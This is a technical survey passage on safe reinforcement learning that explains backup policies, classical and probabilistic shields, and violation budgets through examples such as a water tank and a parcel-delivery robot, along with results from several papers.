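The backup policy must meet the cost limit in every model that is plausible before learning starts. As with SBSRL, this range of models must be wide enough to include the true environment but narrow enough that some policy is safe in all of them.

For the five simulated tasks, Wendl and colleagues trained backup policies in many randomly varied simulators and added a cost where the simulators disagreed. For the tasks with recorded data, they used MOPO with a limit on cost. Both approaches produce a backup that can do part of the task, but somebody still has to judge how far the simulator might be from reality or how well the data cover dangerous situations.

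A backup can also be much simpler. In one of Wagener and colleagues' experiments, a simulated point-like robot earned reward for moving fast around a circle that extended beyond the permitted area, and the backup just braked.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) notes that methods with a safe fallback action and no constraint violations generally also assume that each step can cause only limited harm and that the baseline satisfies the constraint by a known margin. SOOPER similarly needs a limit on the cost per step, which it uses to set λ, and, like OptPess-LP, it needs a backup policy that leaves part of the budget unused.

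### Can the backup recover from the learner's mistakes?

A backup policy that is safe when it controls the whole episode may fail when it takes over halfway through. For example, suppose a robot's braking backup needs 1 metre to stop from 2 metres per second. If the learner speeds up to 6 metres per second, the same brakes need 9 metres, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. If a wall is 5 metres ahead, the backup can no longer stop the robot in time.

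SAILR and SOOPER deal with this by estimating what would happen if the backup took over after the proposed action. A good estimate would trigger the handover while the robot can still stop. But recordings of the backup driving on its own may contain no fast driving, in which case SOOPER's uncertainty penalty should cause an early handover. Each handover also produces data on how the backup performs in an unfamiliar state, which can improve later estimates.

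Once SOOPER hands over to the backup policy, it cannot return control to the learner during that episode, even if the estimate that triggered the switch was wrong and the learner would do better. SAILR tests the learner's proposed action at every step, so the learner can act again when its proposal is no riskier than the backup's. Predictive safety filters also plan a new way to recover at each step.

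Some methods assume that the backup policy always works. Wendl and colleagues criticise an earlier algorithm, MASE, for relying on an emergency stop that can in effect "stop time" in any state. An aircraft in flight has no such stop, though a slow warehouse robot may have something close to one.

The quality of the backup also limits what SOOPER can learn. The regret theorem assumes that, from every state, the backup's expected cost is no higher than the best safe policy's, which is a much stronger requirement than being safe from the initial state. Suppose the best route for a car leads through a narrow gap that a skilled driver can pass safely, but the backup would hit the side if it took over there. SOOPER would block the approach to the gap if the expected damage exceeded the remaining budget. More data would not help, because the backup is unsafe there. Wendl and colleagues acknowledge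 that SOOPER then converges only to the best policy within reach of its backup.

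## Shields that rule out every unsafe action

Unlike SAILR and SOOPER, a classical shield doesn't need a backup policy. Before training, a program computes the shield from a safety specification and a simplified model of the environment, called an abstraction. At each step, the shield blocks every action that could make harm unavoidable later. If the abstraction is correct, the agent never enters an unsafe state during or after training.

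### From hardware to learning agents

Shields come from runtime enforcement, a field of computer science concerned with correcting systems while they run. Earlier methods halted a program that was about to break a rule, inserted or deleted actions, or held actions back until they were clearly safe. Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues observed in *Shield Synthesis* (2015) that none of these methods works for a hardware controller, which has to produce an output at every step without delay.

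Bloem and colleagues give the example of traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. The two roads must never have green at the same time, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must briefly have red before green switches from one road to the other. The full controller may be too complex to verify, but a small circuit attached to it, the shield, can check these three rules and correct any output that breaks them. A shield that always showed red on both roads would obey all three rules but let no ordinary traffic through. Bloem and colleagues therefore also require minimum interference, meaning the shield changes an output only when it has to, and as little as possible.

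Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues applied the idea to a learning agent in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). This is harder because physical systems take time to respond. Most runtime enforcement intervenes only when a system is about to break a rule. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues note in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (2022) that this may be too late for a learning agent. The shield has to keep the agent out of dangerous states as well as unsafe ones.

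### A water tank as a game

Alshiekh and colleagues use a 100-litre hot-water tank as their running example. The agent opens and closes the inflow valve and tries to keep the heater's energy use low. Energy use depends on the water level, but nobody knows exactly how, so the agent has to learn the relationship. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear.

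The specification is in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". With steps of one second, the rule for closing the valve is

G( (open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close) ).

If the valve is open now and closed a second later, it must stay closed for the two seconds after that. The shield can enforce any safety property, which is a rule whose violation always shows up after a finite number of steps. For example, "the tank never overflows" is a safety property, but "the tank is full at some point" is not, because the tank may still fill up later, however long it has been half empty.

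In the abstraction, the inflow is between 1 and 2 litres per second when the valve is open and zero when it is closed. The outflow is always between 0 and 1 litre per second. The level therefore rises by 0 to 2 litres each second if the valve is open, and falls by 0 to 1 litre if it is closed. The abstraction contains no probabilities, and it leaves out the heater because energy use does not affect whether the tank overflows. It divides the tank into 100 one-litre bands and treats the lowest and highest bands as failures, so the level has to stay between 1 and 99 litres.

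A program turns the specification and the abstraction into a two-player game. Each second, the agent chooses a valve setting, and an imaginary opponent chooses any inflow and outflow that the abstraction permits. The opponent wins if the agent ever breaks the specification. Each state records the level band, whether the valve is open or closed, and whether it has been that way for one second, two seconds, or at least three. The six valve situations in each band give 600 states. Two more states represent failure and tank behavior that the abstraction rules out, for a total of 602.

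A strategy that keeps the tank safe under the worst possible flows also keeps it safe under any other possible flows. The guarantee therefore holds even though no adversary controls a real tank, and nobody has to know how likely each flow is.

### Working backwards from failure

To find the dangerous states, the program starts from the unsafe ones and works backwards:

1. Start a list with all the unsafe states.
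2. Add every state in which, whatever the agent does, the opponent can force the game into a state on the list.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes.

In the tank, the first pass adds six states. For example, if the valve has been open for two seconds and the level is 97.5 litres, the valve has to stay open for another second and the level could reach 99.5. The second pass adds three more, and the third adds none. Of the 588 states with a level between 1 and 99 litres, only these nine are dangerous:

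| Valve situation | Time it must still hold | Dangerous levels |
|---|---|---|
| Open for one second | Two seconds | Above 95 litres |
| Open for two seconds | One second | Above 97 litres |
| Closed for one second | Two seconds | Below 3 litres |
| Closed for two seconds | One second | Below 2 litres |
| Open or closed for three seconds or more | None | None |

The first row gives the limit for opening the valve. The level can rise by 2 litres in the first second after opening, and it must then be no higher than 95, so the agent may open the valve only at 93 litres or below. Adding up all three seconds gives the same limit, since 93 + 3 × 2 = 99. A check covering only one second would allow the agent to open the valve at 96 litres, because the level would be at most 98 a second later. The valve would then have to stay open for two more seconds, and the level could reach 102.

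After closing the valve, the agent must wait three seconds to reopen it, and the level can fall by 3 litres in that time. The shield therefore keeps an open valve open until the level is at least 4 litres.

The states that are never added to the list form what game theorists call the winning region. Each of them has at least one safe action, meaning one that keeps the game in the winning region whatever the opponent does. Step 2 would have added any state without a safe action to the list, since the program stops only when there is nothing left to add. For instance, at 98 litres with the valve open for three seconds or more, the agent can close the valve, and the level can't rise.

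The time needed to compute a shield grows linearly with the size of the game, according to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 overview by researchers who helped develop the method.

### Blocking before the choice or replacing after it

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. If it acts before, it gives the agent a list of safe actions. When the tank is at 95 litres and the valve has been closed for a minute, the list contains only "keep closed". If it acts after, the agent can propose any action, and the shield replaces unsafe ones. In the same state, if the agent proposes to open the valve, the shield keeps it closed.

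Giving the agent a list of safe actions lets it choose among them, but the learning algorithm has to accept a different set of actions at each step. Several standard algorithms have "masked" versions that do this. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) justifies masking theoretically for a common class of algorithms and shows that it matters more as the number of invalid actions grows. Replacing unsafe actions works with any algorithm, and even with a policy already trained without a shield.

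Replacement makes it less clear what the agent should learn. Suppose the agent proposes to open the valve at 95 litres, the shield keeps it closed, and the reward for that second is −2. An agent that recorded −2 only for "open" would learn the value of an action that never happened. It should record the reward for "keep closed", the action that the shield carried out. For the rejected action, Alshiekh and colleagues offer two choices:

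- Record a penalty, such as −10, for "open". The agent then learns to avoid opening the valve at this level, although nothing guarantees that its final policy contains no unsafe actions.
- Record −2 for "open" as well. The agent then has no reason to prefer the safe action, because both lead to the same result.

In both cases the shield, unlike SAILR's backup, has to stay in place after training.

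To make replacement less disruptive, the agent can submit a ranking of several actions, and the shield carries out the first safe one. If the ranking has three actions and all are unsafe, the shield picks a fourth, and the agent can update its estimates for all four after a single step.

*Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024) compared masking with replacement in simulated control tasks with continuous actions. Replacement often led to significantly less reward than masking, but it was among the best methods in a quadrotor task.

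A learning algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges with a shield, because the environment and the shield together form another MDP. This holds only if the shield's way of choosing replacement actions stays the same throughout training and the agent can observe the shield's state. An agent that saw only a water level of 50 litres could not tell why the shield sometimes lets it close the valve and sometimes doesn't, because that also depends on how long the valve has been open. The algorithm converges to the best policy that the shield permits, which may earn less reward than the best policy without a shield.

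### Why the guarantee holds

The proof of safety is by induction. The agent starts in the winning region, which contains no unsafe states. Every state in this region has at least one safe action, so the shield always has an action to allow, and every safe action keeps the agent in the region. The agent therefore never reaches an unsafe state, whichever safe actions it chooses. The proof makes no assumptions about the learning algorithm, so it also holds for an agent that acts at random or has learned nothing yet.

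The second guarantee is minimum interference, which means that the shield blocks only actions that any shield must block to be safe in every environment consistent with the abstraction. When the shield blocks an action, the opponent in the game has a sequence of replies that leads to an unsafe state, whatever the agent does later. Alshiekh and colleagues construct an MDP that is consistent with the abstraction and gives every permitted reply a probability above zero. In this MDP, the blocked action carries a risk of reaching an unsafe state that no later action can remove.

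The shield is therefore as permissive as the abstraction allows, but it may be stricter than the real environment requires. If a tank's inflow never exceeds 1.5 litres per second, the agent could safely open the valve at levels up to 94.5 litres. A shield computed for inflows of up to 2 litres per second would block opening it above 93 litres. A more precise abstraction would allow more actions, but someone would have to establish that the inflow never exceeds 1.5 litres per second.

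### When the abstraction is wrong

If the shield's model instead underestimates the inflow, the shield can allow unsafe actions. Suppose a change in water pressure raises the inflow to 3 litres per second. The shield still allows the agent to open the valve at 93 litres, and three seconds later the tank could have received 9 litres, 2 more than it had room for.

The game counts any departure from the abstraction as a win for the agent. Otherwise the opponent could choose any flow and flood the tank from any level, so no shield would exist. But the guarantee then doesn't cover what happens after the departure. The game moves to a single state, which Alshiekh and colleagues call the paradise state, where the agent has already won. If an engineer implemented the construction literally, the shield would allow every action from then on. A level that rises by 3 litres in one second would therefore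 switch the shield off just when the tank is filling too fast. It would be safer to use the paradise state as an alarm and close the valve.

The alarm would not catch every error. If the outflow is 1 litre per second, an inflow of 3 litres per second raises the level by 2 litres per second, which the abstraction permits. The shield would detect the error only when the outflow fell, and by then the valve might have to stay open for another two seconds.

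A shield with a correct model of the flows can also fail if it receives the wrong state. If a sensor reads 2 litres too low, the shield can let the agent open the valve when the tank holds 95 litres, and the tank could overflow. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* similarly notes that a shield can prevent the agent from reaching a state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

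### The first experiments

In the 2017 paper, Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on gridworlds, a simulated car, the Atari game Seaquest and the water tank. In the version published in 2018, they replaced Seaquest with a game similar to Pac-Man.

| Task | What the shield enforced | Time to compute | Result with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 grid | No crashes, and no more than two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 seconds | No violations and faster learning |
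| 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent | No crashes | 0.6 seconds | No violations; best path found in only one of four versions |
| Driving around a block | No crashes into walls | 2 seconds | No crashes and faster learning |
| Seaquest | Surface before the oxygen runs out, but not without divers while there is enough oxygen | Not given | No violations and about the same performance |
| Water tank | The rules above | Under 1 second | Best policy learned much sooner |
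| Pac-Man | No collisions with the ghost | Under 7 seconds | Maze cleared from the first episode onwards |

The car without a shield was still crashing at the end of training. On the smaller grid, an agent given a large penalty for unsafe actions instead of a shield failed to reach the maximum reward.

In the larger grid, the agent found the best path only when it ranked three actions and received no penalty for those the shield replaced. When it proposed a single action or was penalized for replacements, it settled on a worse path.

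These experiments show that a shield need not slow learning down and can speed it up, since the agent doesn't have to discover the dangers for itself. They don't test what happens when the shield's model is wrong. The grid shields used exact models of the environment. In Seaquest, the agent received only the screen image, but the simulator gave the shield direct access to the oxygen level, depth and number of divers, which a real submarine would have to measure.

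*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* warns that a shield can also slow an agent's learning, because experience of unsafe states may help the agent generalise and understand its task.

### A toolkit from 2026

Nearly a decade later, reinforcement learning researchers still rarely used shields. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) attribute this mainly to a lack of software. Their earlier tool, Tempest, was the only one they knew of that could compute shields for environments with random outcomes, but users had to parse its output by hand and write their own code to connect it to a learning algorithm.

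TempestPy, a new library, adds shields to a normal Python training script. The user supplies a model, a safety property and a function that translates the agent's observations into states of the model. Before training, the library calculates the risk of every action in every state, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. A wrapper around the environment then applies the shield, either by giving the agent a list of allowed actions or by replacing disallowed ones. If the agent reaches a state with no acceptable action, the list contains the least risky actions.

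The toolkit also includes MiniGridSafe, a set of small gridworlds with slippery floors and moving adversaries. It generates the model for each gridworld automatically, so the model and the environment always match.

In one test, the agent had to reach a goal without being caught by an adversary that patrolled a fixed route. The shield allowed no risk and assumed the adversary would always make the worst possible move. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the adversary. Over five runs, the unshielded agent never learned to avoid it reliably, and the number of times it was caught kept rising throughout training.

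The second test had a slippery path beside lava. The shields permitted a small risk, and the agent learned quickly with few falls. The agent without a shield also reached a reasonable reward, but it kept falling into the lava throughout training, which would have been hard to tell from its reward alone.

Both tests used environments for which the software could produce a perfect model. For any other environment, someone still has to write the model, and Pranger and Könighofer describe this as a formidable challenge. It requires knowing a special modelling language and judging which details don't matter for safety and can be left out.

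### Is a model unavoidable?

Alshiekh and colleagues consider the need for a model the main drawback of their method, but argue that it is unavoidable. If the safe actions depend on the state of the environment, a shield can block the unsafe ones only if something specifies which actions are unsafe in which states.

The argument, a version of the Heaven or Hell problem, is sound, but it shows only that the information must have some source, which need not be a handwritten model. Later methods try to learn or repair the model from data.

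A shield also needs much less than a full model. The tank's shield needs only four limits on the flows, which an engineer might be able to read off the pipes' specifications. It requires no information about the heater or how likely each flow is. In other environments, such as a busy street, nobody can write down limits that are both reliable and narrow enough to be useful.

### Too many states

The water tank is a small problem, but four such tanks with a shared water supply would have about 600⁴, or 130 billion, combinations of levels and valve situations. Computing time is proportional to the size of the game, so it would grow just as fast.

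Leaving out details that are irrelevant to safety can shrink a model enormously. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the best methods can handle environments with billions of states, but real applications may need far more. TempestPy stores every state separately, so it works only for small models.

Another option is to calculate the shield while the agent is running. Könighofer and colleagues describe a method that uses the time between two decisions to analyse the states the agent could reach in the next few steps. This avoids storing a huge table, but the calculation has no guaranteed time limit. The method therefore only suits agents that can safely stop and wait for the result, which an aircraft cannot do.

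### Safe but unfinished tasks

A shield prevents harm but doesn't ensure that the agent completes its task. A delivery drone that never takes off satisfies every rule against collisions. The shield can also contribute to failure by blocking the only direct route. If the drone doesn't find another route, it may circle safely until its battery runs out.

Liveness properties, which require something good to happen eventually, are difficult to enforce with minimum interference. If the drone must eventually reach its destination, the shield never clearly has to intervene, because the drone might still get there by itself. Under some assumptions, the shield only needs to block actions that would make the goal unreachable, such as draining the battery too far from the destination. One such assumption is that the agent keeps trying every permitted action from time to time. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification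 Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds the liveness requirement into the game, so that the winning region contains only states from which the agent can still meet the whole specification.

In *Follow the STARs*, Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) present a shield with adjustable interference. It changes a trained policy's action probabilities to make actions that lead towards the goal more likely. A user can strengthen this effect while the agent is running, for instance when a robot's battery is low and it has to reach a charging station. At a low setting, the robot mostly follows its original policy and still visits the required places, though less often.

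### Blocking any risk at all

The worst-case game treats a one-in-a-million accident the same as a likely one. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) points out that a classical shield may therefore block most of an agent's actions, even though it interferes as little as its specification allows.

A classical shield would confine the parcel robot to the corridor. If the robot could also stumble there, even once in a million trips, the shield would have to block the corridor too. No safe action would be left, so the program could not compute a shield.

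*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* demonstrates the drawback in a less extreme case. A simulated drone had to deliver a package while the wind pushed it off course 5% of the time. With a shield that allowed no risk over the next 20 steps, the drone took a long detour around a building. With shields that allowed a risk of 3% or 5%, it could fly between buildings, and it learned faster and received more reward.

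## Shields that allow a small risk

A probabilistic shield limits the probability of harm in settings where a classical shield would block nearly every action. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of systems whose sensors and actuators rarely fail but can cause a catastrophe when they do. A probabilistic shield requires a measure of how dangerous each state is if the agent acts as safely as possible from then on.

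### The lowest achievable risk

Suppose the parcel robot also has a 0.1% chance of stumbling on each trip through the corridor, and that a stumble ends its day just as a fall on the landing does. Both routes then carry some risk, but the risk on the landing is 20 times higher.

The minimal reachability probability V_h(s) is the probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps from state s if the agent always takes the safest action. It is 1 for unsafe states. For all other states, V_0(s) = 0 and

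V_h(s) = min_a Σ_{s′} P(s′|s, a) · V_{h−1}(s′),

where P(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. A program can compute this by dynamic programming. It works out the risk over one step for every state, uses the results to work out the risk over two steps, and so on, without comparing whole policies. With one trip left, the robot's minimal risk is 0.001, because the corridor is safer than the landing. With two trips left, it is 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.001, or just under 0.002, and with ten it is about 0.01. The computing time grows linearly with the number of states, actions and steps.

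The horizon h matters because even a tiny risk becomes a near certainty if the agent faces it often enough. Without a horizon, a probabilistic shield could be almost as strict as a classical one. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests setting h to the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time a safety procedure needs.

### Threshold shields and δ-shields

A threshold shield allows an action if the risk of taking it, and then acting as safely as possible, is at most a fixed threshold. With ten trips left, crossing the landing has a risk of 0.02 + 0.98 × V_9, or about 0.029, so a shield with a threshold of 0.05 allows it. If every action's risk exceeds the threshold, the shield needs a fallback, such as braking or allowing only the actions that are almost as safe as the safest one.

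Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare each action with the safest one available instead of with a fixed threshold. Their δ-shield allows action a if

δ · (risk of a) ≤ (risk of the safest action),

where δ lies between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. If the safest action has a risk of 1%, the limit is 2%, and if it has a risk of 40%, the limit is 80%. The safest action always passes, so the agent never runs out of actions.

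In one experiment by Jansen and colleagues, a Pac-Man agent learned to collect dots while avoiding ghosts. They estimated the ghosts' movement probabilities by observing them in small mazes, and looked ten steps ahead. Leaving the dots out of the model reduced one maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². With one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. With two ghosts, in a larger maze, the share rose from 4% to 40%, and with three, only from 1% to 7%. With four ghosts, the agent won no games with or without the shield, although its average score was much higher with it. Looking ten steps ahead was not enough to detect that several ghosts were about to surround the agent.

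### How acceptable risks add up

Both kinds of shield evaluate each action as if the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards. If it doesn't, its total risk can exceed the threshold. For example, with a threshold of 0.05, crossing passes the test on every trip, so the parcel robot may cross ten times a day and fall on about 18% of days.

A δ-shield has the same problem and can also allow risks at odd times. With δ = 0.2, it allows the robot to cross on the first six trips but not on the last four. Early in the day, the many corridor trips still to come raise the risk of even the safest option, so crossing seems less dangerous by comparison. A robot that crosses whenever the shield allows it has an accident on about 12% of days. It also takes its risks at the worst time, because an early fall loses the most reward.

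Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices can violate the specification with high probability. A stricter test assumes the agent will make the worst possible choices later, but they warn that this test can be too restrictive and may leave the agent with no actions.

A shield could instead block an action because of risks the agent took earlier. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* rejects this approach because it punishes the agent for risks that did no harm, and because such rules tend to be conservative and hard to compute. The authors accept that their shield may therefore break the overall limit. More recently, Galesloot and colleagues make the same compromise by ignoring past risk in their shield for offline learning, and *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does so to keep the computation tractable.

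### Why no shield can have both guarantees

A classical shield prevents all harm and never interferes with a safe policy. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues prove that, for any risk limit between 0 and 1, no shield can offer both guarantees in every environment.

Their proof uses an environment that moves the agent to State 1 or State 2, with a probability of 0.5 each. In either state, the agent can choose a safe action or a fatal one. The limit on the probability of harm is 0.5. There are four policies that don't randomise:

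| Action in State 1 | Action in State 2 | Probability of harm | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 0 | Yes |
| Fatal | Safe | 0.5 | Yes |
| Safe | Fatal | 0.5 | Yes |
| Fatal | Fatal | 1 | No |

Suppose the agent arrives in State 1 and proposes the fatal action. If it would have chosen the safe action in State 2, its policy is within the limit and the shield must not interfere. If it would have chosen the fatal action there too, its policy is over the limit. The shield cannot tell these cases apart, because the agent never reached State 2.

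A shield that never interferes with a safe policy must therefore allow the fatal action in State 1 and, by the same argument, in State 2. It then also allows the policy that takes the fatal action in both states, which causes harm with certainty. To prevent this, the shield has to block the fatal action in at least one state, which means interfering with a safe policy.

The shield in the proof has an exact model of the environment and a complete record of what has happened. It lacks information about what the agent would have done if random events had turned out differently, and more memory or computing power would not provide that information.

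The same conflict arises with stricter limits. For a limit of 0.1, suppose the environment leads to State 1, to State 2 or directly to harm, each with probability 0.05, and otherwise ends safely. A policy that chooses a fatal action in one of the two states has a total risk of 0.1, which is acceptable, but a policy that does so in both has a risk of 0.15. The conflict disappears only when the limit is 0, because every possible outcome must then be safe and the shield can be applied without knowing what the agent would have done elsewhere.

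### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

Heck and colleagues propose shields that keep one of the two guarantees and weaken the other. Their optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible wherever chance did not take it. It keeps a running total of incurred risk,

Σ_k Pr(h_k) · ( Q_min(s_k, d_k) − V_min(s_k) ),

over all steps so far, including the proposed one. Here d_k is the agent's choice in state s_k, which may be random, and Pr(h_k) is the probability of having reached that point. V_min is the lowest achievable risk, and Q_min is the risk of making the choice d_k and acting as safely as possible afterwards. The shield allows the choice if the total is at most p − V_min(start), where p is the limit. Otherwise, it allows only the safest actions.

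The pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would have taken the greatest possible risks elsewhere and will do so later. It therefore adds up how much safer the agent's choices have been than the worst ones available,

Σ_k Pr(h_k) · ( V_max(s_k) − Q_max(s_k, d_k) ),

where V_max and Q_max are the corresponding risks if the agent acts as dangerously as possible. Until the total reaches V_max(start) − p, the shield allows only the safest actions.

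In the two-state environment, the optimistic shield allows the fatal action in both states because the action adds 0.5 × 1 to the incurred risk in each state and the limit is 0.5. The pessimistic shield blocks the action in both states.

The difference is smaller for a parcel robot that always wants to cross and has a limit of 0.05. The optimistic shield lets it cross on the first two trips and then keeps it in the corridor. The pessimistic shield keeps it in the corridor for the first eight trips and lets it cross on the last two, because two crossings cannot break the limit. Both robots have an accident on just under 5% of days. The pessimistic shield gives the higher reward, about 67 points a day compared with 65, because a fall late in the day loses fewer points. The optimistic shield is safe here because the robot doesn't randomise. The robot either carries on or falls, and after a fall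 it has no choices left, so the shield's assumption about choices elsewhere cannot be wrong.

### Saturated shields

A shield could also allow the fatal action in only one of the two states. Allowing it only in State 1, for example, limits the risk to 0.5. Allowing it in State 2 as well would break the limit. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if it cannot allow any further policy without becoming unsafe.

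An environment usually has many saturated shields. In the example, another saturated shield allows the fatal action only in State 2. A third allows it in both states, but only if the agent chooses it with probability at most 0.5 in each. None of the three is more permissive than the others, because each allows policies that the others block.

| Shield | Is every shielded policy within the limit? | When can it interfere with a safe policy? |
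|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | No, but the choices made so far always fit some safe policy | Never |
| Pessimistic | Yes | While the choices made so far also fit some unsafe policy |
| Saturated | Yes | When allowing the policy as well would make the shield unsafe |

δ-shields lack even the weaker guarantees in this table. Suppose the limit is 10%, δ is 0.5, the safest action has a risk of exactly 10% and another has a risk of 15%. The δ-shield allows the riskier action, although no later caution can bring the total back under the limit. If the safest action has no risk and the other has a risk of 10%, the δ-shield blocks the second action, although no policy can break the limit.

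Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists but have no general algorithm for computing a complete one. Instead, they build a shield gradually, starting with one that allows only the safest actions. Their method then considers recorded choices one at a time, each with the history that led to it, and adds a choice if the most dangerous policy that the enlarged shield would allow is still within the limit. The resulting shield depends on the order of the choices. If the record starts with the fatal action in State 1, the shield accepts that action and later rejects the one in State 2.

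An online version learns from the agent's behaviour while it protects the agent. It blocks an unfamiliar risky choice the first time and, if the safety check succeeds, allows it from the next episode onwards. If the shield accepted new choices immediately, then in the two-state environment it would accept the fatal action in whichever state the agent reached, so harm would be certain.

### How the shields compare

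Heck and colleagues tested the shields on a small slippery grid, two drone delivery tasks and a power management problem. Their agents were a greedy one that ignored safety, a timid one and one that acted at random. Each table entry gives the greedy agent's probability of harm, followed by the share of its choices that the shield allowed.

| Shield | Power management, limit 5% | Smaller drone task, limit 20% | Larger drone task, limit 20% |
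|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% / 100% | 24.0% / 100% | 91.2% / 100% |
| Classical | 0% / 77.1% | 0% / 20.7% | 0% / 16.0% |
| Additive δ-shield | 47.9% / 100% | 24.0% / 100% | 13.9% / 91.5% |
| Optimistic | 16.1% / 100% | 24.2% / 100% | 58.6% / 96.7% |
| Pessimistic | 0% / 76.7% | 0% / 20.7% | 0% / 16.0% |
| Built online | 4.7% / 83.9% | 16.0% / 53.8% | 19.7% / 73.3% |
| Built from a record | 5.0% / 84.8% | 20.0% / 65.6% | 20.0% / 74.3% |
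| Built from a record, ignoring history | 4.4% / 84.4% | 5.4% / 23.9% | 0% / 16.0% |

The additive δ-shield allows actions whose risk exceeds the minimum by up to a fixed amount. The original δ-shield set its limit at a multiple of the minimum risk. Every task had a policy with zero risk, so that limit was zero and the shield behaved exactly like a classical shield.

Across the 36 combinations of task, agent and limit, the additive δ-shield exceeded the limit 12 times. It often either allowed everything or blocked every risky action. In the larger drone task, however, it was both safe and more permissive than the constructed shields, though its design does not guarantee this.

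The optimistic shield did worse, exceeding the limit in about half of the combinations. It weights each risk by the probability of the path that led there, and any particular path is very unlikely after several random steps. The recorded risk therefore stays small even if the agent would behave dangerously on almost every path. The pessimistic shield was safe but barely more permissive than a classical one.

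The shields built from the agent's choices stayed within the limit and usually allowed more than the other safe shields, but they need a lot of data. Those built from a record used a million steps of the agent's behaviour, although in most cases 40,000 were enough to come close to the final result. Ignoring history worked well for power management but made the shield much stricter in the drone tasks.

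### Violation budgets

The impossibility theorem applies to shields that observe only the choices the agent makes along one path. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) avoids the conflict by having the agent specify in advance where it will take risks.

Their shield attaches a number b to the current state. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this number a violation budget. It is the probability of harm that is still allowed from this point on, and it starts at the overall limit p. At each step, the agent chooses an action a and also declares a budget b(s′) for every state s′ that might come next. The declaration must meet two conditions:

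- The average of the new budgets, weighted by the transition probabilities, is at most the current budget: Σ_{s′} P(s′|s, a) · b(s′) ≤ b.
- No state gets a budget below its minimal reachability probability. An unsafe state therefore needs a budget of 1.

In the two-state environment, the agent starts with a budget of 0.5. It can declare a budget of 1 for State 1 and 0 for State 2, since the average is 0.5. It may then take the fatal action in State 1 but not in State 2. It can also declare the reverse, or declare 0.5 for each state, which allows it to take the fatal action with probability up to 0.5 in either state. It cannot declare 1 for both, because the average would exceed 0.5.

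Every safe policy therefore has a declaration that permits it, while the policy that is fatal in both states has none. The declaration gives the shield the information it lacked in the theorem before the next state is drawn at random, so the agent can't wait until it reaches one state to declare that it would have acted safely in the other.

Budgets also stop the parcel robot from crossing too often. With a budget of 0.05, the robot has to reserve 0.02 × 1 for a possible fall on its first crossing, which leaves (0.05 − 0.02) / 0.98, or about 0.031, if it stays upright. After a second crossing, about 0.011 is left, too little for a third. Unlike SOOPER, the shield lowers the budget to account for the risk of each crossing, even if the robot doesn't fall. The robot can also save most of its budget for the last two trips and earn more.

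The safety proof starts from the average budget, which never rises from one step to the next and so is at most p at any later step. Unsafe states have a budget of 1 and no budget is negative, so the probability of having reached an unsafe state cannot exceed the average budget. That probability is therefore at most p, both during training and afterwards.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that the best policy under the shield gets as much reward as the best safe policy without one, provided the minimal reachability probabilities are exact. The agent doesn't need to remember its whole history, because the budget records everything relevant about past risk.

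Exact probabilities can be hard to compute when there is no time limit. Dynamic programming that starts from zero approaches the true value from below, so stopping early can underestimate the risk. Suppose a machine fails with probability 0.001 per step, whatever the agent does. It will eventually fail, but after 100 rounds the computed risk is still below 0.1. An agent could then enter a state with a risk budget far too small for the real danger. The method therefore uses algorithms that approach the true value from above.

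In experiments on media streaming, four gridworld tasks and Pac-Man, a standard learning algorithm with this shield stayed within risk limits of 0.1% to 5% throughout training. In the gridworlds, it reached or nearly reached the maximum reward. Two widely used constrained algorithms seemed to learn the limits but did not achieve good rewards in every task. The shield usually slowed learning slightly, but it slowed learning much more when the agent had to cross a bridge or walk around a lava field because the direct route was too risky.

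The slower learning may be partly because the agent has to learn how to divide its budget as well as how to act. Unlike ordinary shields, the method also can't protect every policy that proposes actions. A policy trained without budgets doesn't make the declarations the method needs, so someone would have to retrain it or add a rule for dividing the budget.

### What still has to be known

Violation budgets remove the conflict between the two guarantees, but they don't reduce the knowledge a shield needs. Someone must list the unsafe states and supply the probability of every transition that matters for safety. For a classical shield, they only have to specify which transitions are possible. The model for Pac-Man had more than 100,000 states even without the coins, which don't affect safety.

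If the shield uses the wrong probability, it will miscalculate the total risk. Suppose the parcel robot's risk per crossing is really 4% instead of 2%. A robot that keeps to its budget and crosses twice then has an accident on nearly 9% of days, although the shield calculates a figure below 5%. The shield would not detect the error, because a fall is possible in either case.

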